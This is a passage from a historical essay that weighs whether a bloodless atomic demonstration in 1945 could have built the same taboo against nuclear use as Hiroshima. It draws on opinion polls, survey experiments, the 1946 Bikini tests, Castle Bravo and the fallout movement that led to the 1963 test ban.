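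The first half of her reply is convincing about what officials perceived, though Dulles himself saw the taboo as a burden imposed by other people, which is close to what Sagan means by prudence. Nobody can test the second half unless someone uses a nuclear weapon. But Sagan's explanation gives some reason to think a demonstration could also have led to restraint. Prudent leaders who worried about precedent in 1950 already had an awkward one, because their own country had used the bomb twice and then won the war. After a demonstration, the only precedent would have been restraint, and the first president to break it would have taken on more responsibility than the second to do so.

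The economist Thomas Schelling, who gave the Nobel lecture, considered how enemies can keep to a limit without negotiating. They need a limit that both can recognize, which game theorists call a focal point. "No nuclear weapons" meets this requirement, but with "only small ones" or "only against soldiers," each side would draw the line in a different place and suspect the other of cheating. This would explain why Nixon's staff did not treat a mountain pass as a minor target, and why Eisenhower spoke of crossing a line when small nuclear weapons were available.

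Tannenwald objects that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons is not a natural one. A small nuclear shell and a large conventional bomb may do similar damage, so people had to draw the distinction and then defend it against Dulles and improving technology. A demonstration would have established the distinction early, before any general had come to rely on the weapon.

Two of Schelling's other views weaken the support he gives the Franck committee. American officials once hoped to use nuclear explosions for industrial purposes, but gave up the idea in 1974. Schelling thought the decisive argument against it was that harmless explosions would accustom the world to nuclear explosions and weaken the feeling that they were evil. A single solemn demonstration followed by an offer to renounce the weapon is hardly the same as routine blasting, but the hundreds of tests that came after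 Hiroshima would also have come after a demonstration. And in a lecture that Levine attended, Schelling gave Hiroshima and Nagasaki a "biblical" significance. He evidently thought the bombings were part of the reason the line against using nuclear weapons was so strong.

The line against using the bomb may also owe something to Japan's surrender, which gave the bomb its reputation for ending wars. A demonstration would have had the same effect only if it had also brought surrender. But Tannenwald finds that officials did not regard the atomic bomb as decisive in the first five years after the war, and began to think of nuclear weapons that way only when the hydrogen bomb arrived in 1952.

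### How much the victims have to explain

The less horror influenced these decisions, the less a demonstration needed to replace. The earlier assumption that the real bombings left a 60 per cent chance of 80 years without nuclear use implies a risk of about 0.64 per cent a year. If knowledge of the victims had cut the yearly risk by a tenth to reach that level, the chance of 80 years of restraint without that knowledge, and with nothing in its place, would have been about 57 per cent. If it had cut the risk by half, the chance without it would have been 36 per cent. To do as well as the bombings, a demonstration would have had to lower the risk by the same proportion in some other way, for example by drawing a clearer line from the first day.

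The records suggest that the victims mattered most at the beginning, so assuming a constant yearly risk is too simple. Truman spoke about them in private, and Emmerson expected Asians to remember them. By the 1960s officials were relying more on the long record of non-use and the danger of escalation. Suppose, then, that the deaths lowered the chance of an atomic attack in Korea from 15 to 5 per cent and made no difference after that. Without them, the chance of 80 years of restraint would have fallen only from 60 to about 54 per cent. A demonstration could have made up for that loss by reducing the later risk by about a quarter.

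These numbers are guesses, and we cannot get better ones from the documents. Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* points out that historians have read millions of pages about the First World War and still disagree about what caused it, and that it is even harder to explain why a war never happened. But the private records narrow the disagreement. A supporter of the demonstration can accept that Truman's horror was real and important, but then has to explain what would have stopped him, or his allies, in November 1950. For the allies, the answer depends on what the public knew and felt about the bomb by then.

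## What knowledge of the victims did to public opinion

About 85 per cent of Americans approved of the bombings in August 1945, and no large movement against nuclear weapons appeared in the United States until fear of fallout spread in the 1950s. If mass death turned the public against the bomb, this delay needs explaining. And if the deaths horrified so few people at first, it is less obvious that the public would have been more willing to see the bomb used in Korea after a harmless demonstration than it was after Hiroshima.

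### Eighty years of polls

Approval eventually fell. According to Pew Research Center's *80 years later, Americans have mixed views* (2025), 53 per cent of Americans approved of the bombings in a 1990 Gallup poll, and four more Gallup polls up to 2005 found approval between 53 and 59 per cent. In 2015 Pew found that 56 per cent thought the bombings justified. In its June 2025 survey of 5,044 adults, 35 per cent called them justified, 31 per cent called them unjustified and a third were not sure.

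The last drop looks steeper than it was because Pew offered "not sure" as an answer in 2025 but not in 2015. Among people who took a side, 62 per cent called the bombings justified in 2015 and 53 per cent in 2025. The bigger fall happened sometime between 1945 and 1990. Americans learned more about the victims in those years, but they also lived through the hydrogen bomb, fallout, the Cuban missile crisis and Vietnam, and these polls don't show how much each affected opinion.

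Among Americans aged 65 and over, 48 per cent think the bombings were justified. Only 27 per cent of adults under 30 agree, while 44 per cent think they were not justified. Hardly anyone in either group remembers 1945, but the older group grew up among people who had heard about the bomb and the victory in the same week. Perhaps many Americans felt some horror from the start, but it mattered little beside their relief that the war was over, and came to matter more as the relief faded. This is a guess, but it would explain why younger Americans have more doubts about the same deaths.

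A poll that *Fortune* magazine published in late 1945 bears more directly on a demonstration, because one of its choices was to drop the first bomb on an unpopulated area. About one in seven people chose that. About half would have bombed the two cities as the government did, nearly a quarter wished the United States had quickly used many more bombs before Japan could surrender, and only about one in twenty would have used none.

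In later surveys more Americans said that the United States should not have used the bomb at all. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that such answers leave much unclear. Someone who now favours a demonstration strike might support bombing a city if Japan had ignored the demonstration, or might oppose bombing one in any circumstances.

People can also dislike nuclear weapons in general and still accept their use. Pew found that 69 per cent of Americans think the development of nuclear weapons has made the world less safe, while 10 per cent think it has made the world safer. Sukin, Rodriguez and Herzog, in *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, note that some studies find Western publics willing to support nuclear strikes, while others find the same publics want to abolish the weapons. A poll about Hiroshima is therefore a poor guide to what people would accept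 in a future war.

### What Americans heard about the victims

Americans who approved of the bombing in August 1945 knew that it had destroyed a city, but they knew little about how the people there had died. In early September the Australian journalist Wilfred Burchett reported from Hiroshima, in the London *Daily Express*, that people who had seemed unhurt were dying of what he called an atomic plague. American officials disputed such reports. In late November General Groves told a Senate committee that, as he understood it from the doctors, death from radiation was "a very pleasant way to die". In Japan, the occupation authorities censored newspaper coverage of the bombings, and the American government kept film of the injured from the public for years.

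A week or so after Groves spoke, the same committee heard a different account from Philip Morrison, a Los Alamos physicist who had helped assemble the bombs on the island of Tinian and then gone to Japan to study the results (U.S. Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, 1945). He described people within a thousand yards of the explosion who had crawled out of their wrecked houses almost uninjured but usually died two or three weeks later. Their blood stopped clotting and seeped through unbroken skin, and they lost the white cells that fight infection. He explained that nuclear physicists knew the disease as a hazard of their profession. "With the atomic bomb," he said, "it became epidemic." He could not give figures because the government still classified them.

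Morrison also described how help for the injured had collapsed. He had eaten lunch in Hiroshima beside the district's chief medical officer, who was still wearing splints after being trapped in his house for days. Of the city's 300 doctors, more than 260 had been unable to treat anyone, and more than 1,800 of its 2,400 nurses, orderlies and first-aid workers were casualties. Morrison had also seen a railwayman whose whole body was burned black except for the patch under a pale badge on his uniform.

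The senators asked mostly practical questions. Eugene Millikin of Colorado kept returning to whether lead would protect rescue workers. Thomas Hart, a former admiral, doubted that the bomb had changed war in kind and thought Morrison was describing a difference of quantity. When Hart asked about radiation, Morrison agreed that blast and heat had done most of the damage. A transcript is a poor record of what people felt, and these men had a law to write. Still, a senator could hear an eyewitness describe Hiroshima without concluding that the bomb belonged in a separate category from other weapons, and any taboo depends on that conclusion.

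The best-known account, John Hersey's "Hiroshima", filled the whole 31 August 1946 issue of *The New Yorker*. It follows six survivors, including two doctors, a clerk and a tailor's widow with three children, through the explosion and the months after it. Hersey wrote plainly and did not argue about whether the attack was right. The issue sold out, and actors read the text over national radio. Stimson's reply to critics of the bombing appeared about six months later. But Hersey's readers did not start a mass movement, and most of them had probably approved of the bombings a year earlier.

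Survivors were slower to reach a wide audience. They founded their national federation, Nihon Hidankyo, only in 1956, after fallout had made people anxious about nuclear weapons. The federation won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024, partly for showing through witness testimony that nuclear weapons must never be used again. The dates suggest that fear of fallout gave many people a reason to listen to the survivors. After a demonstration, people would have had the same fear of fallout but no survivors to listen to.

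### Who would use the bomb in an imagined war

Since about 2010, political scientists have used experiments to try to measure the aversion to nuclear weapons. They typically write a fictional news story about a war, give different groups of people versions that differ in one detail, and compare their answers. Because people are assigned to versions at random, the changed detail should account for any large difference between the groups.

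*Atomic Aversion*, an experiment by Press, Sagan and Valentino, asked Americans about a strike on an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria and varied how likely conventional and nuclear weapons were to destroy it. Washington Monthly (2011) reported on an early version in which a small majority preferred a nuclear strike with a 90 per cent chance of success to a conventional one with a 70 per cent chance. They accepted the end of 66 years of non-use for a modest military gain. Those who objected to a nuclear strike mainly feared setting a precedent that might lead to nuclear attacks on the United States. Their concern was for future Americans rather than the Japanese victims of 1945, and a demonstration need not have weakened it.

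Sagan and Valentino later surveyed Americans on a version of the 1945 choice set in Iran. In their scenario, the United States is fighting a ground war it will win, but an invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers. The president can instead bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, 67 per cent preferred a conventional bombing that killed 100,000 civilians to continuing the invasion. For a nuclear strike, 55.6 per cent preferred it when it killed the same number, and 47.7 per cent when it killed two million. About 59 per cent said they would approve if the president ordered a nuclear strike, even if they would not have chosen it themselves.

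Changing the weapon from conventional to nuclear reduced support by about 11 percentage points, with the same number of dead. Killing twenty times as many people reduced it by another 8. So Americans have some aversion to nuclear weapons as such, and in this experiment it reduced support at least as much as an additional 1.9 million deaths did. But it was far too weak to stop a majority from choosing the smaller nuclear attack. Stanford's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* summarises the results as showing that American views on using nuclear weapons have not fundamentally changed since 1945. Approval of the original bombings had fallen a lot by then, but many people would apparently make the same decision again in similar circumstances.

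Paul Slovic and colleagues ran the newest and largest version of the experiment for *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, surveying 2,957 American adults online in the autumn of 2024. They varied the expected American losses from 100 soldiers to 40,000, and in one version gave no number. Support for killing 100,000 Iranian civilians rose from 13.8 per cent when the story gave no number to 50 per cent when 40,000 soldiers were at risk. Support for killing two million rose from 14.8 to 35.9 per cent. More than a fifth of respondents would have used a nuclear weapon to save 100 soldiers.

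Slovic's group attributes this partly to psychic numbing, a loss of feeling as the number of victims grows. People also seemed to judge the Iranian deaths by comparing them with the American ones. One respondent thought 100,000 foreigners for 40,000 Americans was "ok" but two million was not. Across the different versions, support averaged 31.6 per cent for the smaller nuclear strike and 27.6 per cent for the larger one, which would have killed 1.9 million more people.

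Women were more willing than men to use the bomb in every version of the story that gave a number of American deaths, but less willing when it gave none. Yet in Pew's survey only 20 per cent of women thought the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were justified, compared with 51 per cent of men. The surveys used different samples, but the contrast suggests that people can condemn the 1945 bombings and still choose something similar when they think about the soldiers it might save.

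The targets in the Syrian and Iranian stories could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The same was true in experiments that the political scientist Joshua Schwartz ran in the United States and India and described in Lawfare. Between 37 and 54 per cent of his respondents supported nuclear use, and they were no less supportive when a friendly foreign country carried out the attack. These cases resemble Korea or Vietnam more than a confrontation with Moscow. If American voters in the early 1950s felt as these respondents do, public opinion would have done little to restrain a president.

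### Deaths, descriptions and kinds of injury

Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, came closer to separating reactions to the weapon from reactions to the deaths it causes. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults to imagine that Japan was at war with China and Russia, and that the United States might attack a munitions factory in one of those countries. Each person judged ten pairs of possible strikes. For each strike, the researchers randomly assigned one of six types of weapon, a 65 or 95 per cent chance of success, and "some", "many" or "a massive amount" of casualties.

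The number of casualties affected respondents' choices most. But even with casualties and the chance of success held constant, they preferred cyber attacks, then conventional weapons, then cluster munitions, and liked chemical, biological and nuclear weapons least. Seventy-six per cent chose a non-nuclear strike with a moderate chance of success over a nuclear strike with a high chance. This aversion to nuclear weapons is much stronger than Press, Sagan and Valentino found. Allison and colleagues think the longer list of alternatives is part of the reason.

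Respondents may also have rejected nuclear strikes on China and Russia because both countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons, even if the casualties were described in the same words. Those words were also vague, and people may picture more deaths when they read that a nuclear bomb will kill "a massive amount" of people than when they read the same about a cyber attack. The 11-point gap in the Iranian story is a cleaner measure of aversion to the weapon itself, because the story gave an exact number of dead and Iran had no nuclear weapons.

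The two studies seem to disagree about whether people care how many die, probably because Allison and colleagues showed people two strikes side by side, whereas most respondents to the Iranian stories at first saw only one. Slovic's group tested this by adding a bomb that would kill 100,000 after people had chosen between the ground war and a bomb that would kill two million. Support for the larger bomb fell from 27.6 to 5.1 per cent. But the smaller attack now looked merciful (one respondent called it "kind of like a bargain"), so total support for using either bomb rose to 40 per cent.

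A higher death toll probably doesn't automatically lead to more restraint. A large number of deaths makes little impression by itself, and it can look acceptable next to a larger one. In August 1945 Americans could compare the dead of Hiroshima with the losses they expected from an invasion of Japan, which may have made it easier to approve of the bombing.

Detailed descriptions seem to have more effect. In a survey cited by Koch and Wells in *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don't Understand the Consequences?* (2019), a third of Americans said they would support a nuclear strike on North Korea. Koch and Wells suspected that many of these supporters had no clear picture of what they were supporting. Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support* (2022) summarises two experiments that Koch and Wells ran in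 2018 on representative samples. In one, some respondents read vivid information about what conventional and nuclear attacks do to people and buildings. The other varied what respondents read about the risk of nuclear retaliation. Both the vivid descriptions and an explicit risk of retaliation lowered support for a nuclear strike.

The descriptions worked partly by making readers feel more sympathy for the civilians and less inclined to blame them for their government's actions. They also made readers think about what such an attack would do to themselves and their own country. Koch and Wells concluded that the taboo, if there is one, is fragile, because without this information many Americans, sometimes a majority, were willing to attack.

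Nearly all of these people must already have heard of Hiroshima, yet a page of description still changed some minds. Knowing that a bomb once destroyed a city is evidently different from picturing what it did there. This supports the view that survivors' testimony matters, but it also suggests that the memory of 1945 restrains people only if someone keeps retelling what happened.

It is harder to say whether the kind of injury matters. The three weapons at the bottom of Allison and colleagues' list can kill by radiation, poison or disease, which fits the idea that people find some ways of dying more repellent than others. But these weapons are also hard to aim and face more legal restrictions, and the experiment varied only their names, so it can't separate these explanations. Smetana and colleagues had earlier found that Americans disliked chemical weapons more than nuclear ones. A better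 experiment would tell one group about deaths from burns and another about the same number of deaths from radiation sickness.

An experiment on testimony would need a similar comparison, with one group reading a survivor's account and another reading a doctor's equally detailed forecast of what the next bomb would do. If the forecast worked as well, the warning would not have needed real victims. Koch and Wells's result shows that description can change minds, but not whether the events described must have happened.

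### What people who know about Hiroshima cannot tell us

Pew found that 83 per cent of Americans know at least a little about the bombings, so researchers running any experiment of this kind cannot recruit a large group of ordinary adults who know "nuclear" only as the name of a powerful explosive. The 11-point drop in support when a strike was nuclear could come from Hiroshima, or from decades of films, drills and missile crises. Random assignment cannot separate these causes, because people bring the same history to every version of the story.

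That history may also push some answers the other way. Many Americans learn that the bomb ended a terrible war and saved soldiers from an invasion, and respondents who believe this have a reason to choose the bomb again in a story modelled on 1945. If Japan had surrendered after a demonstration, without an atomic attack, Americans would have had neither the photographs of the victims nor the example of a city's destruction ending a war. Nobody can measure how far the two effects cancel out.

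Another objection, from Gelpi and Assaf (2020), is that these experiments use fictitious scenarios without real political stakes. In their own study, they used statements Donald Trump had made about nuclear weapons during the 2016 presidential campaign. Larkin and Goddard (2025), in *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse*, think the field has become absorbed in survey methods at the expense of theory. They think people weigh several moral rules against each other. Someone who wants to limit the killing might oppose nuclear weapons altogether, or support a small, precise one if it would kill fewer people than a long conventional war.

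Outside an experiment, opinion may also be steadier than these results suggest. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco asked a representative sample of Russians about using nuclear weapons against NATO countries. Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication* reports that opinion had stayed stable despite the war and the accompanying nuclear threats. A paragraph in a survey can change how people answer the next question, but that does not mean that a single report in 1945, whether from a bombed city or a desert demonstration, would have changed their opinions for years.

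### How much a test could have supplied

The main reason Morrison gave in his testimony for calling the bomb a revolution had little to do with injuries, and a demonstration could have conveyed it very well. He had watched hundreds of bombers leave Tinian to burn a city, one every fifteen seconds for an hour and a half. The atomic attack needed about 25 people from Los Alamos and one plane carrying a bomb. Japanese civilians could hope for some warning of a thousand-bomber raid, but now any single aircraft might destroy their city at any hour. Anyone who saw the New Mexico explosion and knew that a plane could carry the bomb could have recognized the same danger.

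A test near the ground could even have shown the danger of contaminated soil more clearly than the bombings did. Morrison told the senators that the explosion in New Mexico had left a lot of radioactivity on the soil, but that the amount was negligible in the two cities, where the bombs went off high in the air. The first men to enter the New Mexico site rode in a lead-lined tank, and he thought they would have been "fried" if they had got out. Foreign delegates kept out of that area would have learned that a bomb could make land dangerous to enter.

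Instruments and furnished houses would have helped people imagine an attack on their own town. If the Army had released readings of heat, pressure and radiation at measured distances, newspapers could have used them to draw circles on a map of London or Chicago. This could have produced the fear for oneself that Koch and Wells found. Estimated death tolls would probably have had less effect, because people in the experiments responded weakly to large numbers alone.

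Animals could have shown burns and delayed deaths from radiation. Doctors could have explained that people would die in the same way, and physicists already knew enough about radiation sickness to make the warning credible. But sick animals would have been unlikely to make anyone feel sorry for enemy civilians or stop blaming them for the war. A test also could not have produced people like the railwayman with the unburned patch on his chest, or a chief medical officer with almost no doctors left.

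A demonstration would therefore have been better at making people fear for themselves than pity others. By the 1960s, when Soviet missiles could reach American cities, that fear might have been enough to turn the public against nuclear use. In November 1950, most Americans had little reason to expect an atomic attack in return for one on China or Korea, so restraint at home would have depended more on pity. The polls of 1945 suggest that even the real bombings had not produced much pity.

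Without victims, opposition to using the bomb would probably have been weakened more abroad than in the United States, because Asians would have felt less of the revulsion that Emmerson expected. Nearly all the polls and experiments have been conducted on Americans, so they are little help in judging this effect.

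## What the tests watched by the world did

In July 1946, eleven months after Hiroshima, the United States exploded two atomic bombs in front of foreign witnesses at Bikini, a coral atoll in the Marshall Islands. Neither explosion in the tests, called Operation Crossroads, killed anyone on the day. The witnesses included 22 observers from the eleven countries, including the Soviet Union, on the United Nations commission that was then discussing international control. The Franck committee had asked for much the same audience a year earlier.

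Hydrogen bomb tests in the 1950s alarmed far more people, but one of them also injured hundreds. These tests are the nearest thing to a trial of the Franck proposal. All of them came after Hiroshima, which limits what anyone can learn from them.

### Two bombs at Bikini

The Navy wanted to know what the bomb did to ships. Many people thought it had made navies obsolete, and the Army Air Forces hoped to prove them right. Lindley (1946), in *Breath-Holding Before a Blast*, told Newsweek's readers that the tests were not intended "to show the world what a powerful weapon the atom bomb is". But some people close to the government saw a diplomatic use for them. According to the National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016), Conant argued that the Russians were more likely to accept control if the United States kept its strength and went on producing bombs, whereas the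 Franck committee had wanted to win them over by offering to stop production.

The tests in July 1946 made the Baruch plan, the American offer then under discussion, look worse. Truman had moved the first explosion from 15 May to 1 July to avoid a clash with the United Nations talks. Baruch presented his plan on 14 June, and senators authorised the tests the same day, according to the National WWII Museum's *Operation Crossroads*. The radio commentator Raymond Gram Swing told his listeners that "we strive to save civilization, and we learn how to wreck it".

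The tests also displaced the 167 inhabitants of Bikini. In March the Navy moved them to another atoll, telling them it was for the good of mankind, and they have never been able to return permanently. The Navy then anchored old and captured warships in the lagoon and put goats, pigs and rats aboard in place of crews.

On 1 July a bomber dropped a plutonium bomb of the Nagasaki type, which exploded with the force of 23,000 tons of TNT. It missed the aiming point by several hundred yards and sank five ships. Most reporters were about 20 miles away, in bright sunshine, and many treated the test as nearly a dud. Colonel Lyle Seeman, an aide to Groves, reported that the heat, blast and sound were only faintly perceptible at that distance, even to someone who knew when to expect them. The observers who were so moved in New Mexico had watched before sunrise, some of them from less than six miles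 away.

William Laurence, the science correspondent of the New York Times, was one of the few people who could compare the explosion with earlier ones, because he had seen both the New Mexico test and the bombing of Nagasaki. According to Time's *Test for Mankind*, he noted that the head of the cloud was 4,400 feet across after five minutes, compared with about 7,500 in New Mexico. Simon Alexandrov, who was in charge of uranium for the Soviet bomb project, pointed at the cloud, shrugged and said, "Not so much."

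Part of the disappointment came from what people had expected. Newsweek had reported fears that the explosion would turn the oceans to gas, and thousands of people in Los Angeles planned to spend the day in the mountains in case of a tidal wave. Paris newspapers announced that the world was going to blow up. The Federation of American Scientists, a new group with many members from Los Alamos, had warned that the number of sunken ships would be a poor measure of the bomb. The bomb destroyed everything within about a square mile, which at sea might contain only one or two ships. Few people remembered the warning when most of the fleet was still afloat.

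*Time* reported that the French communist newspaper *L'Humanité* wrote that the bomb had "lost some of its prestige", and that a London clerk had rather hoped to see Nelson's hat fall off in Trafalgar Square. The New Zealand Listener's *A Bomb Falls* (1946) concluded that the world was where it had been a month earlier. American Heritage's *Big Bang at Bikini* (1996) describes how its author, a historian, waited tensely by the radio, and the strange sense of relief that followed.

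The tests give reason to doubt that a demonstration would have been convincing on its own, but much of the observers' reaction came from choices that the organisers of a demonstration could have made differently. They could have put the guests closer, fired the bomb from a tower before dawn, and built houses for the blast to destroy. Observers in 1945 also would not have been told beforehand to expect the end of the world.

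### The explosion that poisoned the lagoon

About a third of the American journalists went home before the second and more important test, on 25 July. This time the bomb exploded 90 feet under water. It threw up a column of water more than a mile high, which fell back and sent a radioactive mist rolling over the ships. Nine of them sank. The rest were radioactive, and four days later inspection parties still could not safely spend any useful time aboard those near the centre. All the pigs on the target ships died within a month.

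Sailors tried to scrub the ships clean. Stafford Warren, the doctor responsible for radiation safety, kept urging Admiral William Blandy, who commanded the operation, to stop the work. *Learning the Wrong Lessons from Hiroshima* (Jacobs, 2022) describes how Warren finally persuaded him on 10 August by showing him an image of a fish from the lagoon, made when the fish's radiation exposed the photographic plate it lay on. Blandy called off the work, but by then thousands of men had spent two weeks in contaminated water and on contaminated ships.

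A few days earlier Blandy had looked at the target ships and told reporters, "This is a form of poison warfare." He added that the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki had not been a poison attack. *Bikini Bomb* (1946), in New Zealand's Greymouth Evening Star, reported his remarks. American officials had been trying since 1945 to keep people from comparing the bomb with gas. Tannenwald quotes a *New Yorker* article from the month before the tests, which said the Army wanted to show that its new bombs deserved the same respect as rockets, mines and sixteen-inch shells. Blandy, the admiral in charge of the tests, made the comparison with poison because of an explosion that had killed only animals.

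So a test could show people that the bomb was a kind of poison if it went off in the right place. An explosion high over Tokyo Bay would have hidden this, and one on a desert tower would have shown some of it. The underwater test showed it best, and more clearly than the organisers had expected.

The public learned only part of what had happened. Time's *Atomic Age Lesson* quotes Warren warning afterwards that two bombs in the water beside the Statue of Liberty, with the wind in the right direction, could turn Manhattan into a ghost town for 50 to 100 years. But the military kept secret the details of the contamination and its finding that the first bomb would have killed the crew of every ship within a mile. The day after the first test, newspapers reported that goats on one battleship were calmly eating hay. By the end of September, 35 per cent of the animals exposed to that explosion were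 dead, including some that researchers had killed to study.

According to Jacobs, the military hid the scale of the disaster until 1948, when David Bradley, a doctor on the radiation team, described it in *No Place to Hide*. The book sold very well, but no mass movement followed. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and Americans began to worry about a direct attack instead.

Military planners saw uses for the contamination, though it might have made the bomb seem unusable to outsiders. A secret evaluation in 1947 treated lasting radioactivity as a way to stop an enemy from rebuilding and to terrify people who had not been hit.

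### What people thought before and after

Social scientists knew about Crossroads in advance and used it to measure the effect on public opinion. A committee chaired by the sociologist Leonard Cottrell arranged two rounds of surveys, in June and August 1946, using ordinary polls and long interviews. Eberhart (1947) reported the results, mainly from the interviews.

By August, 98 per cent of Americans had heard of the atomic bomb, including many who had never heard of the United Nations. Many Americans were surprised that the bomb had not sunk more ships. But the tests had not changed the general belief that it was unlike any other weapon, and only about 1 per cent said its danger had been exaggerated.

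They were not very frightened, though. Half said they were not at all worried about the bomb, and only a quarter admitted they were worried. Just one in seven of the unworried gave a reason that implied there was no threat, such as the American monopoly or a future defence. Most of the others accepted that the bomb was dangerous but saw no point in worrying about something they could not control. "I know the bomb can wipe out cities," one said, "but I let the government worry about it."

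Laurence, back from Bikini, had a gloomier explanation for this calm. He called the tests a "tragedy of errors" because of their effect on public attitudes, and warned that the world might suffer badly for it. Davis (1946) quoted him in *Behind the “Experiment” at Bikini*, published in a Trotskyist newspaper, and blamed the Navy and the press for deliberately making the bomb seem ordinary. Eberhart's interviews support Laurence about the complacency but not about its cause. Only 1 per cent of the people interviewed said that the danger was exaggerated, and more should have said so if the tests had eased their fear. They seem to have treated the bomb as they treated most distant problems.

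The survey weakens the Franck committee's argument more than the indifference to the Bikini tests does. The committee had assumed that people who understood the danger would want an international agreement, but Americans who knew something about the United Nations were overwhelmingly against letting it control the bomb. Most of them took the proposal to mean giving the secret away to foreign countries, though many had just told the interviewer that other countries would soon have the bomb anyway. After two bombings and two public tests, they were impressed by the bomb but saw no need to give it up. Some thought it made peace easier to keep, since nobody would dare to start a war.

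### An audience that already knew

These tests don't show how a demonstration would have affected people who had never heard of Hiroshima, because anyone who already thinks the bomb is revolutionary has little to learn from another explosion.

A small calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a witness in 1945 thinks the atomic bomb is equally likely to be something new in war or just a bigger explosive. He then sees an explosion that is ten times as likely if the bomb is something new, so he should become about 91 per cent sure that it is. A witness in 1946 who is already 95 per cent sure because of Hiroshima would become 99.5 per cent sure after seeing the same thing. No survey would detect the second witness's change, although the two explosions were equally good evidence.

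But Hiroshima may also have protected the bomb's reputation, because people who learned that the ships had stayed afloat already knew that the same weapon had destroyed a city. The audience at a first demonstration would not have known this and might have agreed with Alexandrov. The calculation assumes that the witness sees something impressive, and Crossroads shows that organisers could not count on that.

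Later tests fit the idea that people who already know about the bomb learn little from explosions. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, Moore reported in *Nuclear Tests By India And Pakistan Have Little Effect On Public Opinion* that American views of the bomb and of the risk of nuclear war had changed little in a decade.

Crossroads is more useful evidence about trust, because the Soviet observers knew what the weapon could do and still had to decide whether to believe the American offer. An American who talked to them on the observers' ship reported that they wanted nothing to do with the Baruch Plan, which they said left the United States too powerful. When he reminded them that the Americans had promised to destroy their bombs, they answered, "But we don't believe you." *Pravda* wrote that the test had undermined faith in American talk of disarmament.

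The Franck committee would have said it had predicted this, since the Americans had used the bomb in secret and then asked for trust. That may be partly right, but the observers, like other foreign delegates on the ship, also objected to the temporary monopoly the plan left the Americans. A demonstration alone would not have ended that monopoly.

### The hydrogen bomb

On 1 November 1952 the United States tested the first full-scale hydrogen bomb at Eniwetok, another atoll in the Marshall Islands. It exploded with the force of about 10 million tons of TNT, roughly 500 times that of the Nagasaki bomb, and destroyed the island it stood on. No foreign observers attended, but the news still made a strong impression on political leaders, who had lived with the atomic bomb for seven years.

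Truman mentioned the test in his last State of the Union message, in January 1953, and told Congress that a war with such weapons was not "a possible policy for rational men". In March 1954 the Soviet prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, said that another world war would mean the end of civilisation. His colleagues made him retract the statement within weeks, because party doctrine held that only capitalism would perish.

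Churchill told the House of Commons in March 1955 that the atomic bomb, for all its terrors, had not carried mankind "outside the scope of human control". He said everything changed in February 1954, when the American congressman Sterling Cole gave a speech describing the 1952 hydrogen bomb test. Churchill had agreed to the bombing of Japan, yet the description of a test that hit no city shook him more than the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He was speaking a year after Cole, and after a much more harmful test, so he may have simplified the story in hindsight, but he still dated the shock to Cole's speech.

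Churchill's fear is the best evidence that a leader could learn fear from a test, but it gives little support to the 1945 proposal. The scientists had only a small atomic bomb to show, and Churchill thought people could manage that weapon. He also did not want to give up the hydrogen bomb despite his fear, and in the same speech he defended his government's decision to build one.

Tannenwald argues that hydrogen bombs made an all-out attack seem pointless because they were out of proportion to any aim a war could have. But they did not make it seem pointless to use the small nuclear weapons that American planners were starting to build, and that Eisenhower and Dulles tried to make ordinary. A taboo on all nuclear use required people to object to the small weapons too. Fallout gave them a reason, since even a small bomb could leave radioactive material behind.

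### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test at Bikini on 1 March 1954, the bomb exploded with a force of 15 million tons of TNT. Its designers had expected about 5 million because they misjudged how one ingredient, lithium-7, would behave. Fallout drifted east over inhabited islands, and American forces took two days to evacuate the people living there.

Hundreds of islanders received dangerous doses of radiation. Jacobs cites later calculations that the people of Rongelap, an atoll about 150 kilometres from Bikini, were exposed on average to as much radiation as people 2.4 kilometres from the centre of the Hiroshima explosion.

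The 23 men of a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, were 80 or 90 miles from Bikini when they thought they saw the sun rise early, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation*. Two hours later, white ash, mostly irradiated coral, began to fall on the deck and continued for several hours. The men were ill before they suspected what the ash was. They landed with 40 tons of tuna and shark, some of it dangerously radioactive, and one of the men died six months later.

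Castle Bravo was neither bloodless nor intended as a demonstration. The American government tried to hide how far the radiation had spread, but the world found out when a fishing boat returned to port with its crew sick from fallout. Some observers called the accident a second Hiroshima, a comparison that made sense only because people knew what had happened in the first.

### From fallout to the test ban

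Scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests that can cause cancer, in animal bones and milk products by July 1953. After Castle Bravo many more people took notice. Tannenwald traces a movement that spread over the next few years through North America, western Europe and Japan, and drew in churches, scientists, students and housewives. In April 1957 the medical missionary Albert Schweitzer appealed by radio for an end to testing. Protesters sailed boats into test zones. In February 1958 the new Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in Britain drew 5,000 people to one meeting.

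According to Tannenwald, one of the movement's main achievements was that people stopped seeing nuclear weapons as huge explosives and came to see them as closer to chemical or biological weapons. Blandy had made the same comparison in 1946, with little effect. In the mid-1950s, American polls began to show majority support for a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Western governments took the protests seriously enough to put peace groups under surveillance and to suppress information about radiation.

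In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing. The Americans had set off 35 explosions in the Pacific that spring and summer, so they had recent data. The pause lasted until 1961. Two years later the three governments became the first to agree to stop testing a weapon when they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

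Besides public pressure, the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 helped bring about the treaty. It had frightened both superpowers, and their leaders were looking for things they could agree on. The treaty also restricted them less than it seemed to. It banned the atmospheric tests that put strontium in people's milk but allowed underground tests, which both countries continued for decades while their arsenals kept growing.

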